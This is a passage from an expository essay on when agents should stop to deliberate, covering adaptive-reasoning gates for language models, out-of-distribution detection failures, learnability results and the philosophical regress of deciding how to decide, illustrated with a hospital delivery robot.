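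Sometimes a gate has nothing to learn because longer reasoning has no advantage. In Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, Kassenaar and colleagues' model either solved a problem in about 300 tokens or didn't solve it at all. An earlier version of their gate, with only a short and a long mode, always collapsed into using one mode on this task. It chose the long mode every time if there was no bonus for short answers, and the short mode every time if the bonus was too large. In the formula, L was close to zero on every problem, so the reward constants determined which mode the gate chose.

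### Learned gates on unfamiliar tasks

Training can fit a gate to the stakes and base rates of the training tasks, but these may differ in other tasks. Several gates have still worked well on new tasks. De Sabbata and colleagues tested theirs on questions from 57 school and professional subjects outside the training data. It used 29% to 55% fewer tokens than an earlier training method, with accuracy at most 1.8 points lower. With one model, it shortened the reasoning by 35% in American history, where reasoning didn't help, but by only 12% in mathematics, where it did.

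Kassenaar and colleagues' gate also adjusted to the difficulty of new mathematics problems. It used 76% fewer tokens than the original model on primary-school word problems, but only 12% fewer on problems from a very hard competition. *AdaptThink* (2025), another gate trained only on mathematics, generalised well to questions on other subjects, and according to the paper, broader training should improve this further. The gate in *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) skipped thinking on 31.3% of a set of graduate-level science questions without lowering performance. The gates in *Dr.LLM* (2025), which skip or repeat parts of the network, lost an average of 0.85 points on eight tests they weren't trained on.

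These results are encouraging, but most of the tests use exam-style questions with one correct answer, much like the training data. Average accuracy can also hide mistakes, because it hardly changes when a gate wrongly skips thinking on a few hard questions and thinking makes no difference to the rest.

Routers, which send each question to one of several language models, have been tested on larger changes. The router in *LLM Router* (2026) lost only 0.74 points when trained on science and engineering questions and tested on the humanities and social sciences. It lost 11.43 points when its training excluded every question from an especially hard exam, but it still ranked the models better than the alternatives did, scoring 0.64 where guessing would give 0.5. *SeLMRoute* (2026) found that routers became less accurate on sets of questions left out of training, and treats leaving out a whole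 field, such as mathematics or coding, as an even harder test.

*Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) tested routers on unfamiliar questions against a policy of always using the best single model. No router beat that policy when cost didn't count. To do so, a router would have had to identify the questions that the best model gets wrong and a usually weaker model gets right. Some of those cases may have been luck, since the data included only one response from each model to each question.

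## New situations that cause no surprise, and surprises that do not matter

No threshold helps if the signal stays the same when the situation changes. Suppose a delivery robot uses the same hospital corridor several times a day. One morning, builders remove the floor just past the last door, leaving a two-metre drop. The robot's camera faces forward, and its software encodes walls, doors and people but not the height of the floor, so the encoded images look the same as on any other morning.

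The robot checks for unfamiliar scenes with the nearest-example score, −max cos(e, eᵢ), and calls a slower planner when the score is above −0.9. To keep the arithmetic short, let each embedding contain two numbers and let the stored examples be (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). Today's embedding is (0.75, 0.66). Its cosines with the stored examples are 0.997 and 0.979, so

score = −0.997

This score is well below the threshold, so the robot drives on. A threshold of −0.998 would stop the robot in this scene, but it would also stop it on almost any morning when someone had put up a poster or parked a trolley. If the embedding had a third number, 0 for a level floor and 1 for a drop, the cosines would be 0.70 and 0.69 and the score −0.70, so the original threshold would stop the robot.

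Other signals stay low too. If the robot predicts each camera image with probability 0.99, every step until the fall carries about 0.01 bits of surprise. Several models trained on safe crossings would all predict another safe crossing, so their disagreement would be close to zero.

### Confidence that grows with distance

The corridor passes the check because it is so close to the stored examples. But a network can also give an answer with high confidence when the input is far from all its training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for ReLU networks, a very common design in which each unit passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the score for every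 class is a linear function of the input.

Now take an input and multiply it by larger and larger numbers. Because the regions are finite in number and have no dents, the input eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there, the gap between the highest score and the others keeps growing in proportion to the distance. With two classes and a gap that grows by 0.5 per unit of distance d,

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5d))

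which is 73% at a distance of 2, 99.3% at 10 and 99.995% at 20. It makes no difference if all the training examples were within 2 units.

The theorem holds for almost every direction if no two classes have identical weights in the final region. It also requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values have a fixed range. Hein and colleagues therefore scaled up random noise images until the network was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. When they forced the scaled images back into the valid range, four ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of them.

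Their remedy was to train the network to give low confidence to noise images and to versions of those images altered slightly to make its confidence as high as possible. With this training, the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on photographs of house numbers fell from 80% to 26%, but its confidence on photographs of other kinds of object, from the similar CIFAR-100 set, stayed at 76%. The remedy worked for inputs that looked very different from the training images but not for new objects in similar photographs.

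A network whose units respond only near stored training examples avoids the problem. Hein and colleagues also proved that such a network assigns nearly equal probability to every class when an input is far from those examples. Nearest-example scores have the same advantage, but they measure distance between embeddings, which contain only what a network has learned to encode.

### Unfamiliar pictures that carry less surprise

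A more direct approach is to train a model to give a probability to every possible image and raise an alarm when that probability is low. This is Shannon surprise applied to whole images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this approach could fail completely. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, and the average surprise was 3.464 bits per number for new CIFAR-10 images but 2.389 for SVHN images.

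| Image | Total surprise |
|---|---|
| New images of familiar kinds (CIFAR-10) | about 10,600 bits |
| House numbers (SVHN) | about 7,300 bits |
| A uniform image of a single value | about 1,800 bits |

If a model were trained on CIFAR-10 images, an alarm for high surprise would hardly ever go off when the model was given a house number. Two other kinds of generative model had the same problem. It didn't occur in reverse. A model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 images a lower probability than it gave house numbers.

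Nalisnick and colleagues traced the result to simple statistics. The two sets have similar average pixel values, but the pixels in the house-number images vary less around those averages. Suppose a model has learned that familiar inputs consist of 100 independent numbers, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Leaving out a constant, the surprise of an input in natural units is half the sum of its squared numbers. This averages 50 for familiar inputs, but only 25 for a new kind of input with the same means and a variance of 0.5. Making images greyer also raised their probability under the trained model, which fits this explanation.

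In this example, one could detect the new inputs by raising an alarm when surprise is unusually low as well as when it is unusually high. The surprise of familiar inputs has a standard deviation of about 7, so a surprise of 25 is 3.5 standard deviations below average. But a new kind of input with the usual amount of surprise would still go undetected.

Researchers have proposed other causes and remedies. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) attributes the problem to fitting a single model when many others would explain the training data equally well, and proposes a Bayesian approach that accounts for them. Nalisnick and colleagues averaged five models and got almost the same result as with one, so simple averaging is not enough. Others trained detectors on artificial outliers made by altering familiar images. In *Robust Out-of-Distribution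 Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) found that those detectors fail on some other image sets, and proposed a likelihood ratio that needs no outliers.

*Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) shows how uneven such remedies can be. All the models in the table learned from small pictures of clothing. The figures are AUROCs, here the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image scores as more unusual than a randomly chosen familiar one. The input-complexity method adjusts the probability a model gives an image to account for how simple the image is. Likelihood regret measures how much better the model would fit an image if part of the model were tuned to that image alone. The last column shows results for the paper's own method.

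| Unfamiliar images | Plain probability | Input complexity | Likelihood regret | Frequency-regularized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16.5% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 90.9% |
| Japanese characters | 63.0% | 62.9% | 99.2% | 88.7% |
| Photographs of scenes | 100% | 50.8% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Random noise | 100% | 49.0% | 99.9% | 100% |

Correcting for complexity solved the problem with digits, but it reduced the detector's accuracy to about chance on scenes and noise, which the detector had identified perfectly using plain probability. Likelihood regret worked well throughout, but it requires retuning the model for every image, and that takes a lot of computation when the signal is meant to reduce it.

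Better generative models have not removed the difficulty. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a modern image generator, the Diffusion Transformer, could also fail badly as a detector. They argue that the probability of an input under a model of familiar data is the wrong quantity to use. Suppose familiar readings follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0, new ones follow a normal distribution with a mean of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Readings of 2 and −2 are equally surprising under a perfect model of the familiar data. Yet a reading of 2 is about 7 times as likely among new cases as among familiar ones, while −2 is about 400 times as likely among familiar ones. Telling new cases from familiar ones requires this likelihood ratio, which depends on what the new cases look like.

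### Features that leave out the change

Li and colleagues also tested detectors that use a classifier's features or outputs. These detectors are closer to the robot's check. They trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to tell dogs from cats, and its features for the two overlapped heavily. A distance score based on those features had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

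To find out how well any score could do, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector would never have the unfamiliar ones to train on. The classifier's remaining errors indicate how far the features fail to separate the two groups. On a difficult set of new objects, the AUROC was still more than five points short of perfect, even with a very large model trained on internet-scale data. Larger models reduced this gap only slowly.

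Sometimes the features do capture the difference, but many of them are irrelevant to it. Li and colleagues kept only the combinations of features that best separated the familiar images from a particular unfamiliar set. This raised the AUROC of the distance score by more than ten points on average. But the combinations that worked best for one unfamiliar set made the score worse on others, so the designer would have to know what kind of novelty to expect.

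Checks on a classifier's confidence did poorly too. The researchers tested 14 image models, using a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, these checks missed more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones.

Information about movement can reveal changes that a single image hides. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, trained a model to predict what a robot will observe next from its recent images, positions and actions. In a simulated task where the robot pushes a T-shaped block, they changed the block's colour in some tests and reduced its friction in others. A block with less friction looks the same but slides differently. The model's uncertainty was generally higher after both kinds of change than in normal runs. A loose floor panel in the corridor might give a similar warning by shaking under the wheels,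 but an open drop doesn't affect the robot's motion until the robot reaches it.

Language models can also differ in what they treat as unusual. Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, had three models call the same tool repeatedly and made it fail on rare occasions. When not asked for an explanation, the models differed in whether they treated an identical failure as an anomaly. This was a small study of models with seven or eight billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about the strongest current ones.

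### Values and stakes that change out of sight

Hodge and colleagues define covariate shift as a change in how often different inputs occur while the relation between inputs and correct labels stays the same. For example, a vision system trained on daytime images may have to work at night. A check for unfamiliar inputs suits this kind of shift. In the corridor, by contrast, the inputs are the same as before but now lead to a fall, and no score calculated from the inputs alone can detect that change.

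Even adding the drop to the robot's map may not help. If the robot planned with the updated map, it would choose another route. But after hundreds of safe trips, the corridor's cached value is clearly higher than that of the next-best route, and both values are almost certain. Under the rule of Keramati and colleagues, the estimated gain from planning is therefore almost zero. Editing the map changes neither the cached values nor their certainty, so the robot doesn't plan and never uses the new entry. The overtrained rats were in much the same position, because spoiling the food had not made the lever's stored value less certain.

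Daw and colleagues' agent allows for change because it never becomes completely certain. But this general allowance is no larger on the morning the builders arrive than on any other morning. A more specific solution is to list the facts that each stored route depends on, as PLANEX1 did for its plans, and to replan whenever one of them changes on the map. This works for changes to the listed facts.

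The consequences of a mistake can change even when every prediction comes true. Suppose the robot usually carries letters, but today it has a blood sample that spoils after 10 minutes. The floor is intact, and the trip takes 12 minutes, exactly as the robot predicted. The robot never has a state prediction error, and it has a reward prediction error only when the sample arrives spoiled.

The threshold should fall as the stakes rise. In the earlier calculation, increasing the gain for correcting an error from 100 to 1,000 lowered the required likelihood ratio from 2 to 0.20. If the blood sample raises the stakes that much, the robot should plan even when its signal is uninformative, with a ratio of 1. A robot whose threshold was tuned for letters will still require a ratio of 2.

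Schumann and colleagues' driver model could detect this problem, because its surprise signal measures how far the expected outcome falls short of the best possible one. If the robot preferred fresh samples and forecast its arrival time, the signal would rise before the robot set off. But computing the signal takes some planning, and the robot also has to know how long the sample lasts.

### Noise that stays surprising

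False alarms can be just as persistent as misses. Suppose a television in the corridor shows one of 1,024 channels at random each time the robot looks. Even after the robot has learned that all channels are equally likely, every glance carries

surprise = −log₂(1/1,024) = 10 bits

Researchers who build curious agents call this the noisy-TV problem, because an agent that seeks surprise may never stop watching the screen. A robot that starts planning at 3 bits of surprise would stop to plan every time it looked at the screen.

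One reply is to measure learning progress instead of surprise:

progress = average surprise earlier − average surprise recently

For the television, this is 10 − 10, or zero. For a lift that follows a regular pattern, surprise might fall from 3 bits to 1 as the robot learns the pattern, so progress is 2 bits. Wu (2015), in *Computational Curiosity*, describes the general principle as directing learning towards new, learnable regularities and away from noise.

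Learning progress indicates where further observation is useful, but not when to plan. Measuring it takes repeated observations, so it can't serve as a warning about a corridor that is dangerous for the first time today. It can be high for a pattern that is easy to learn but affects no decision, such as a new arrangement of posters. It is zero both for noise and for a real pattern too complicated for the agent's model. Wu points out that a person may be curious about something and yet realise that there is little to learn, for instance because a firewall blocks the information. Most learning algorithms, by contrast, are designed on the assumption that there is something to learn.

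Another reply is to use epistemic uncertainty, for example by measuring the disagreement among several models. Once the models have all learned that the 1,024 channels are equally likely, they make the same prediction, so their disagreement is zero however surprising each channel is. This solves the television problem without requiring a long series of observations at the moment of choice.

But models can also agree about an input that none of them has learned to handle, as they do at the drop. Li and colleagues argue that more data can make this worse. As familiar examples accumulate, the range of models consistent with them shrinks, until the remaining models disagree about almost nothing, including unfamiliar inputs. They tested this with a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks that tracked the uncertainty in its final layer. With more training data, it became worse at detecting unfamiliar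 images and approached the performance of an ordinary classifier with no such measure.

Uncertainty about which label to give an input can also be mistaken for unfamiliarity. Many photographs in ImageNet, a large collection used to train image classifiers, contain several objects, so more than one label would be correct. Models trained on ImageNet were much less certain about these photographs than about others in the collection. When Li and colleagues used confidence-based scores to tell these photographs from ones showing new kinds of object, the AUROC was only about 60%, where 50% is chance.

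### What a detector can learn from familiar cases alone

Two groups have studied mathematically whether a better method could avoid all these failures. In their setting, a learner sees only familiar inputs and must produce a rule that separates them from new ones. Detection is learnable if a single method, given enough examples, gets as close as desired to the lowest possible error rate for every combination of familiar and new inputs that the assumptions allow.

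Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved that this is impossible without assumptions about the inputs. One reason is overlap. If safe and dangerous corridors can have the same embedding, a rule has to treat them alike. If drops are rare, the rule with the fewest errors lets the robot through, and if they are common, it stops the robot. But the learner is trained only on safe corridors, so it can't estimate how common drops will be or determine which rule is better.

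Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that detection can remain unlearnable even when no input can be both familiar and new. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and either kind of input could lie in them. If a proportion α of the inputs are new, then for every learning method there are cases in which its expected error is at least α(1 − α). When α is 10%, this minimum is 9%. A detector that never raises an alarm has an error of 10%, so no method can guarantee an improvement of more than one percentage point. The result disproved a conjecture, from an earlier version of Fang and colleagues' work, that detection is learnable whenever a perfect rule exists and the set of candidate rules is simple enough for ordinary learning.

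Stronger assumptions make detection possible. The table summarises what Garov and Chaudhuri proved. In every row, no input can be both familiar and new. The last column shows whether one can state in advance how many examples will be enough.

| Further assumption | Learnable? | Number of examples known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| New inputs are more than a known distance from all familiar ones | Yes | Only if familiar inputs also fit within a region of known size |
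| The density of familiar inputs, or of new ones, changes no faster than a known rate | Yes | Only if familiar inputs also fit within a region of known size |
| Familiar inputs fill a region without dents or holes, in two or more dimensions | No | No |
| The same, and familiar inputs have a density, so they can't be concentrated on the region's edge | Yes | No |

The second row has the simplest method. If every new input is more than a distance τ from every familiar one, the learner can draw a ball of radius τ around each example and accept only inputs that fall inside a ball. This detector never misses a new input, and its false alarms become rarer as more examples fill in the gaps. But it can need an enormous number of examples, because the number of balls required to cover a region grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

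Suppose the robot's designers set τ at 0.5. Today's two-number embedding is 0.08 from the nearest stored example, so it lies inside a ball and the robot drives on. The theorem is still valid, but its assumption is false for this embedding. If the embedding included the height of the floor as a third number, the distance would be 1.00 and the detector would reject the scene. The guarantee therefore depends on a fact about the representation that the learner can't check from familiar examples.

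Fang and colleagues found an exact condition for another setting, in which inputs are bounded and familiar data can have only finitely many distributions. For each distribution, a single rule must come close to the best possible performance both at accepting familiar inputs and at rejecting every kind of new input that might accompany them. They conclude that no single algorithm will work everywhere and that different situations need different detectors. Garov and Chaudhuri are more optimistic about practice, suggesting that existing detectors may do well on standard tests because the test data happen to have convenient properties, such as a clear separation between familiar and new images.

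### Promising to catch particular changes

A designer who knows what kind of change to expect can provide examples of it. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class for anything else. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the third class because they resemble cups, but it did not reliably put hamsters and mice there, which are closer to porcupines.

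Training on outliers can also make a system worse at its ordinary work. In another test, Li and colleagues trained a network to give low-confidence predictions on a broad set of unfamiliar images. This improved detection of most new kinds of object, but the network's accuracy fell by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images, such as noisy ones, which it should still have classified correctly. A general measure of novelty doesn't distinguish new conditions a robot should handle, such as a dimly lit corridor, from those it should avoid, such as a corridor with no floor.

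Conformal calibration limits false alarms but not missed failures, so it doesn't fill this gap. Ward and colleagues calibrated their threshold on normal runs, so they had to measure how well it detected failures on particular examples, including blocks with new colours or less friction.

For the delivery robot, a sensor that points at the floor and stops the wheels at any drop deeper than five centimetres would be simpler than a novelty detector. It would work at a familiar staircase as well as at a new hole, because it measures the danger directly. The designers could also test it. If the robot stopped at all 300 test drops, they could reasonably claim that it misses fewer than 1% of drops like those, since a robot that missed 1% or more would have less than a 5% chance of stopping at all 300. The test would not cover wet floors or closed glass doors, which would need their own sensors and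 tests.

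## Whether a cheap trigger ends the regress or moves it

A floor sensor can stop the delivery robot at a drop without any deliberation, but only because its designers have already thought about drops, chosen a limit of five centimetres and tested the result. Whether such a device solves the regress problem depends on which of three problems one has in mind:

- The regress of process is about whether deciding ever stops, so that the agent can act.
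- The regress of cost is about effort. Even if deciding stops, each level may take more time and computation than it saves.
- The regress of warrant is about justification. Wherever the agent stops, something has to make it reasonable to trust the level at which it stopped.

### Whether deciding ever stops

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle described a regress in 1949. If acting intelligently requires thinking about how to act, and that thinking must also be intelligent, then the agent has to think about how to think, and so on. Ryle concluded that an agent can think well without first considering the standards for good thinking.

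Icard (2014), in *The Algorithmic Mind*, sketches an agent that works this way. It has a monitor with only two possible outputs, "think" and "act":

1. When the agent faces a decision, the monitor runs, at a small fixed cost.
2. If the output is "act", the agent takes the action it currently favours.
3. If the output is "think", the agent picks a question to work on. The question can be about the decision itself or about how best to think about it.
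4. When the agent has an answer, or gives up, the monitor runs again.

This agent can think about how to think, at any number of levels, but it never has to do so before acting. The monitor is "reflexive rather than reflective", as Icard puts it, and might only compare the importance of the decision with a cut-off. If the agent considers whether to think, the monitor has already selected thinking. Icard left tests of the full design to later work. In simpler simulations, an agent that used a quick rule to decide how long to think did better than any agent that always thought for a fixed time.

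A reflex of this kind settles whether to start thinking, but the thinking ends only when the monitor's output is "act". If the output after each round is "think" again with probability r, then

average number of rounds = 1 / (1 − r)

This is 2 if r is 0.5 and 10 if r is 0.9. If r is 1, the agent never acts. This could happen to the robot that passes a television showing random channels if it looks at the screen after each round of planning, because each look will surprise it and trigger another round.

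A limit on the number of rounds or on the total time prevents this, regardless of the signal. The FrozenLake agent had a limit on how long it waited for a plan, and the autonomous boat holds its position if an answer comes too late. A reflex with a time limit therefore ends the regress of process, although the resulting action may be bad.

### Whether each level adds to the cost

An endless series of levels need not take endless effort. Suppose planning takes an amount of effort c, and each level of deciding how to decide takes a fraction f of the effort of the level below. If f is less than 1, then

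total effort = c + fc + f²c + … = c / (1 − f)

Here f is the ratio of the effort spent at each level of deciding to the effort spent at the level below it, with planning at the bottom. If f is 0.1, infinitely many levels would add only about 11% to the effort of planning. If f is 1 or more, the total grows without limit as levels are added. Whether the total stays finite therefore depends on whether deciding how to decide takes less effort than deciding.

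Lin, Kolobov and colleagues show in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* that deciding whether to keep planning is no easier if the agent insists on the best possible answer. One of their examples is a Mars rover that has to choose what to do as a sandstorm approaches. Planning longer improves its choice but uses power and leaves the rover exposed. At every step it can either follow its current plan or pause to plan a little longer.

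Finding the best sequence of pauses is a planning problem of its own. Each state in this new problem combines the rover's situation with the internal state of its planner. If there are 1,000 possible situations and the planner passes through 10,000 internal states, the new problem has up to ten million states. Lin and colleagues prove that the time needed to solve it grows at most as a fixed power of the time needed to run the planner. That sounds encouraging, but they give three reasons why the method is impractical:

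- Solving the new problem takes appreciably longer than solving the original one.
- Their way of setting up the new problem runs the planner until it finishes. By then the rover has the answer that it was deciding whether to look for.
- The rover would have to know in advance what each step of its planner will do.

The rover would also have to divide its time between planning and deciding whether to plan, which is an even harder problem. In the formula, f is above 1.

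Choosing what to think about can be hard even when the agent knows exactly what its thinking will achieve. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm describe a newspaper company that has a few hours overnight to improve its delivery routes in three cities. It knows how much it will save by running its route-finding program for any length of time on each city. With five hours, it can save 2.5 units by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it can save 4 units by spending them all on the third. The company therefore can't find the best six-hour schedule by adding an hour to the five-hour one.

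Conitzer and Sandholm prove that the general version of this problem is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The problem becomes much easier if each extra hour on a city always saves less than the hour before. But many programs don't meet this condition, because they need some time to set up before they save anything.

These results apply to finding the best answer, and a rough answer can take far less computation. At each step, Lin and colleagues' approximation estimates how much the agent would gain from one more step of planning if it could never plan again afterwards. The method can overlook planning that helps only after several steps, as with the tornado simulations, but it did well in their experiments when good timing could make a large difference. Icard cites an earlier program for the board game Othello that used past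 experience to estimate the value of searching further. It searched 13 times more efficiently than the standard algorithm.

Triggers can save even more when the signal is a by-product of acting, because f is then close to zero. This ends the regress of computation for a robot that already predicts its next observation, but not for an agent that has to plan before it can compare variances, or for a robot that runs an extra model of over a billion parameters to check each scene.

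### What makes it reasonable to stop

An agent can stop quickly and with little effort at a level it shouldn't trust. Philosophers and economists have offered several accounts of what justifies stopping.

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, considers a person who can take either $100 or a gamble. The gamble pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. He can see the number, so he has all the data, but he doesn't know what the data imply. He can also test the number, buy a book of testing methods, or find out which book to buy.

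Lipman builds the full set of options in rounds. He starts with the actions and adds every way of reducing the person's uncertainty about them. The person may also be uncertain about those methods, so the next round adds every way of reducing that uncertainty, and so on. In general, the set is still incomplete even after infinitely many rounds, one for each whole number, because a procedure that used one computation from each round would belong to none of them. Lipman proves that the set stops growing if the rounds continue beyond these, into the transfinite numbers, and if no single computation can reveal too much at once. The completed set includes every way of thinking about the options in it, so no higher level is left to consider, and the person takes whichever option looks best to him.

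These rounds are part of Lipman's argument, not something the person goes through himself. Lipman argues that economists can consistently describe someone of limited ability as choosing what he sees as the best way to decide. But the person's view of what is best may be badly wrong. The robot in the corridor with the missing floor fits this description, since driving on looks best to it.

Thorstad objects that hierarchies this long have little to do with the problems that limited agents face. He also cites the economist Philippe Mongin, who found that a related kind of solution exists only if the agent's way of deciding leads to the same action whatever the state of the world, which would mean ignoring all evidence.

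The philosopher Jon Elster proposed that the agent should at some level stop deliberating and satisfice, meaning take an option that is good enough. Someone booking a hotel might take the first room she finds that costs under $150, has at least three stars and is within five miles of her conference. But as Thorstad points out, she first has to choose those limits and the order to look at hotels in, and she needs a way to adjust the limits if no room meets them. She could deliberate about each of these, just as a designer could deliberate about a trigger's threshold. Stopping early also doesn't guarantee a good enough result.

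Hanti Lin, another philosopher, argued in 2014 that deliberation has to end after finitely many steps. On his account, an agent is justified in ending it once further thought about how to decide is no longer clearly better than taking one of the available actions. This seems right for the driver approaching her last exit. But the agent still has to judge whether more thought would be clearly better, and that judgement may be unreliable. Nothing in the corridor makes further thought look better to the robot, so it would be justified in driving on.

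Harris (2021), in *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value*, reaches a similar answer for people who are unsure which principles should guide their decisions. Harris points out that thinking for longer is always one of the options, so a person can never avoid choosing. They should take whichever option looks best at the time, and think further only if thinking looks best. If someone hurrying to an important presentation sees a five-cent coin on the ground, thinking about whether to pick it up can gain them at most five cents, so it isn't worth more than a few seconds.

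Harris argues that rival accounts demand too much. One requires people to reason as far as they can, and another requires them to calculate a value on which their judgements at every level agree. A passer-by who did either while a child was drowning would be too late to help. But Harris assumes that a person can always make a quick first judgement of what looks best, and this judgement has the same role as a trigger. Harris also acknowledges that a new regress may start for someone who doubts the principle itself, and offers no solution.

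Thorstad's approach judges each level by its own results, so a trigger can be good without guaranteeing good actions. In one of his examples, urgent problems with work and bills take up all of a mother's attention, and as a result she takes out a loan she can't repay. She may have divided her attention as well as she could, even though the loan was a mistake. Similarly, the best threshold in one of the earlier calculations caught 74% of wrong defaults, and the 26% it missed are no reason to change it.

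On this view, people may also face only the first few levels of the regress, because they can't act on considerations at the higher ones. Even if someone could deliberate at the twelfth level, it may be rational not to, since such thinking would take too much effort and be too unreliable. Thorstad suggests that people decide how to think largely by attending to feelings that arise as they think, such as a sense of being wrong.

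This explains how stopping at a trigger can be rational even when the resulting action is not. It also means the case for a trigger depends on its expected performance, and someone needs evidence about that.

### The relocation argument

Critics can accept all of this and still object that the regress has only moved. A trigger is only as reliable as its threshold, its features and the cases that shaped it, and a low reading doesn't show that any of these suit the current situation.

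An engineer could add a second detector to warn when the first is unreliable. But the second detector also depends on a threshold, a set of features, and the cases used to develop it. The engineer must either keep adding detectors or stop at one that no other detector checks. The agent no longer deliberates about how to decide, but someone must still decide what to trust.

Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and the ABC Research Group recommended simple rules of thumb because, they argued, trying to make the best decision within limits leads to an infinite regress, as the agent has to decide how much information to consider. Feeney (2001), in *Simple heuristics*, replies that in certain cases these rules too lead to an endless series of decisions about how best to decide.

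Icard gives an example of how narrow a fixed rule can be. A program uses the length of a list to pick one of three methods for sorting it, which is faster than always using the same method. But the rule is no use for any other choice, and the program would have no way to use new information, such as that one of the methods had become unreliable.

However, a trigger can be reliable without anyone having shown that it is, just as a thermometer can be accurate before anyone checks it. The relocation argument therefore doesn't prove that every agent that stops at a trigger is making a mistake. Under the argument, evidence for trusting a trigger has to come from something other than its own signal, such as tests or past results, and that evidence covers only situations similar enough to the ones that produced it.

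Moving the question can also make it easier to answer. Icard distinguishes between designing an agent and deliberating as one. A person entering a maze for the first time can physically walk straight to the exit, but telling her to take the shortest route doesn't help if she doesn't know it. She can follow a rule such as always trying the leftmost path first and turning back at dead ends. Someone with a map can work out how well that rule does in this maze before she goes in. Like the person with the map, designers often have more time and information than the agent will have, and they can test dangerous cases safely.

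Defenders of triggers have at least three replies to the relocation argument. Each can be tested on the corridor, where the situation changes but the signal doesn't.

### Paying for the design once

One reply is that designers only have to design the trigger once, and the agent can then use it many times. If a team spends 1,000 hours designing a trigger and the agent uses it for ten million decisions, the design time averages 0.36 seconds per decision. That is worthwhile if each unnecessary round of planning takes three seconds and the trigger prevents many of them.

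The calculation assumes that the same design suits all ten million decisions. If changing conditions forced the team to start again after every 1,000 decisions, the design work would add an hour to each decision. The delivery robot would need a new threshold when it began carrying blood samples instead of letters, and new features when builders began removing floors.

In the corridor, the original design doesn't protect against drops because nobody considered them. The designers could fit a floor sensor, but they first have to learn that the robot needs one. They can't learn this from the robot's own signal, so they may learn it from an accident. Spreading the design effort over many decisions answers the worry that each level of deciding how to decide adds more effort, but it doesn't justify trusting the trigger in conditions the designers didn't consider.

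### Adding a second detector

Another reply is that a few detectors can be enough even if nothing checks the last one. Suppose the first detector misses 10% of dangerous situations. How much a second one helps depends on how many of those missed situations it catches.

| Share of the first detector's misses that the second also misses | Situations that both miss |
|---|---|
| 10% (independent failures, if the second also misses 10% overall) | 1% |
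| 50% | 5% |
| 100% | 10% |

If the detectors fail independently, each added detector catches 90% of the dangerous situations that the earlier ones missed. Out of 100 dangerous situations, the first detector catches 90 on average, the second catches 9 more, and the third catches 0.9 more. But each detector adds almost as many false alarms as the one before. If each one independently gives a false alarm in 5% of safe situations, the share of safe situations with at least one false alarm is 5% with one detector, 9.8% with two and 14.3% with three. At some point, the unnecessary planning caused by another detector will outweigh the benefit of the few extra dangers it catches. The designers can therefore have a good reason to stop adding detectors, even though no further detector checks the last one.

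It is hard to know how often both detectors miss the same drops. Suppose the first detector misses 30 of 300 test drops. Only those 30 show whether the second detector catches what the first one misses. By the same reasoning as for the floor sensor, catching all 30 would let the designers claim that the second detector misses fewer than 10% of such cases. To claim fewer than 1%, they would need about 300 cases that the first detector had missed.

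Detectors that use the same features are likely to fail together. In the corridor, ten more checks on the same camera images would all fail to trigger. A floor sensor helps because it measures something different. But a new danger that affects none of the detectors' measurements will go undetected, however many detectors there are.

### Planning at random

An agent can also plan on a random share of its decisions, whether or not any signal calls for it. If it plans on 1% of them, then

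chance of planning at least once in 50 decisions = 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39%

After 300 decisions the chance is about 95%. This safeguard uses no features, so it still works when a change causes no surprise.

Planning on 1% of decisions does little for the robot in the corridor, which has only one decision to avoid the drop and so a 1% chance of planning in time. To have a 90% chance, it would have to plan on 90% of its decisions, and a trigger would then have little point. Planning also helps only if the robot's map includes the drop. A planner that relied on the same camera images would choose the same corridor.

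Random planning is much better at finding changes that cause small, repeated losses. Suppose the builders instead open a door that would save the robot two minutes on every trip, and they add it to the map. The old route works as well as ever, so nothing surprises the robot, and it could keep using that route indefinitely. If it plans on 1% of its trips, it will find the door after 100 trips on average, having wasted about 200 minutes.

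Someone still has to choose how often to plan. Let r be the share of decisions on which the agent plans at random, c the cost of planning once, h the chance of a new silent change at each decision, and ℓ the loss per decision until the agent finds the change. If changes are rare enough that the agent usually finds one before the next occurs, then

average cost per decision ≈ rc + hℓ/r

best r = √(hℓ/c)

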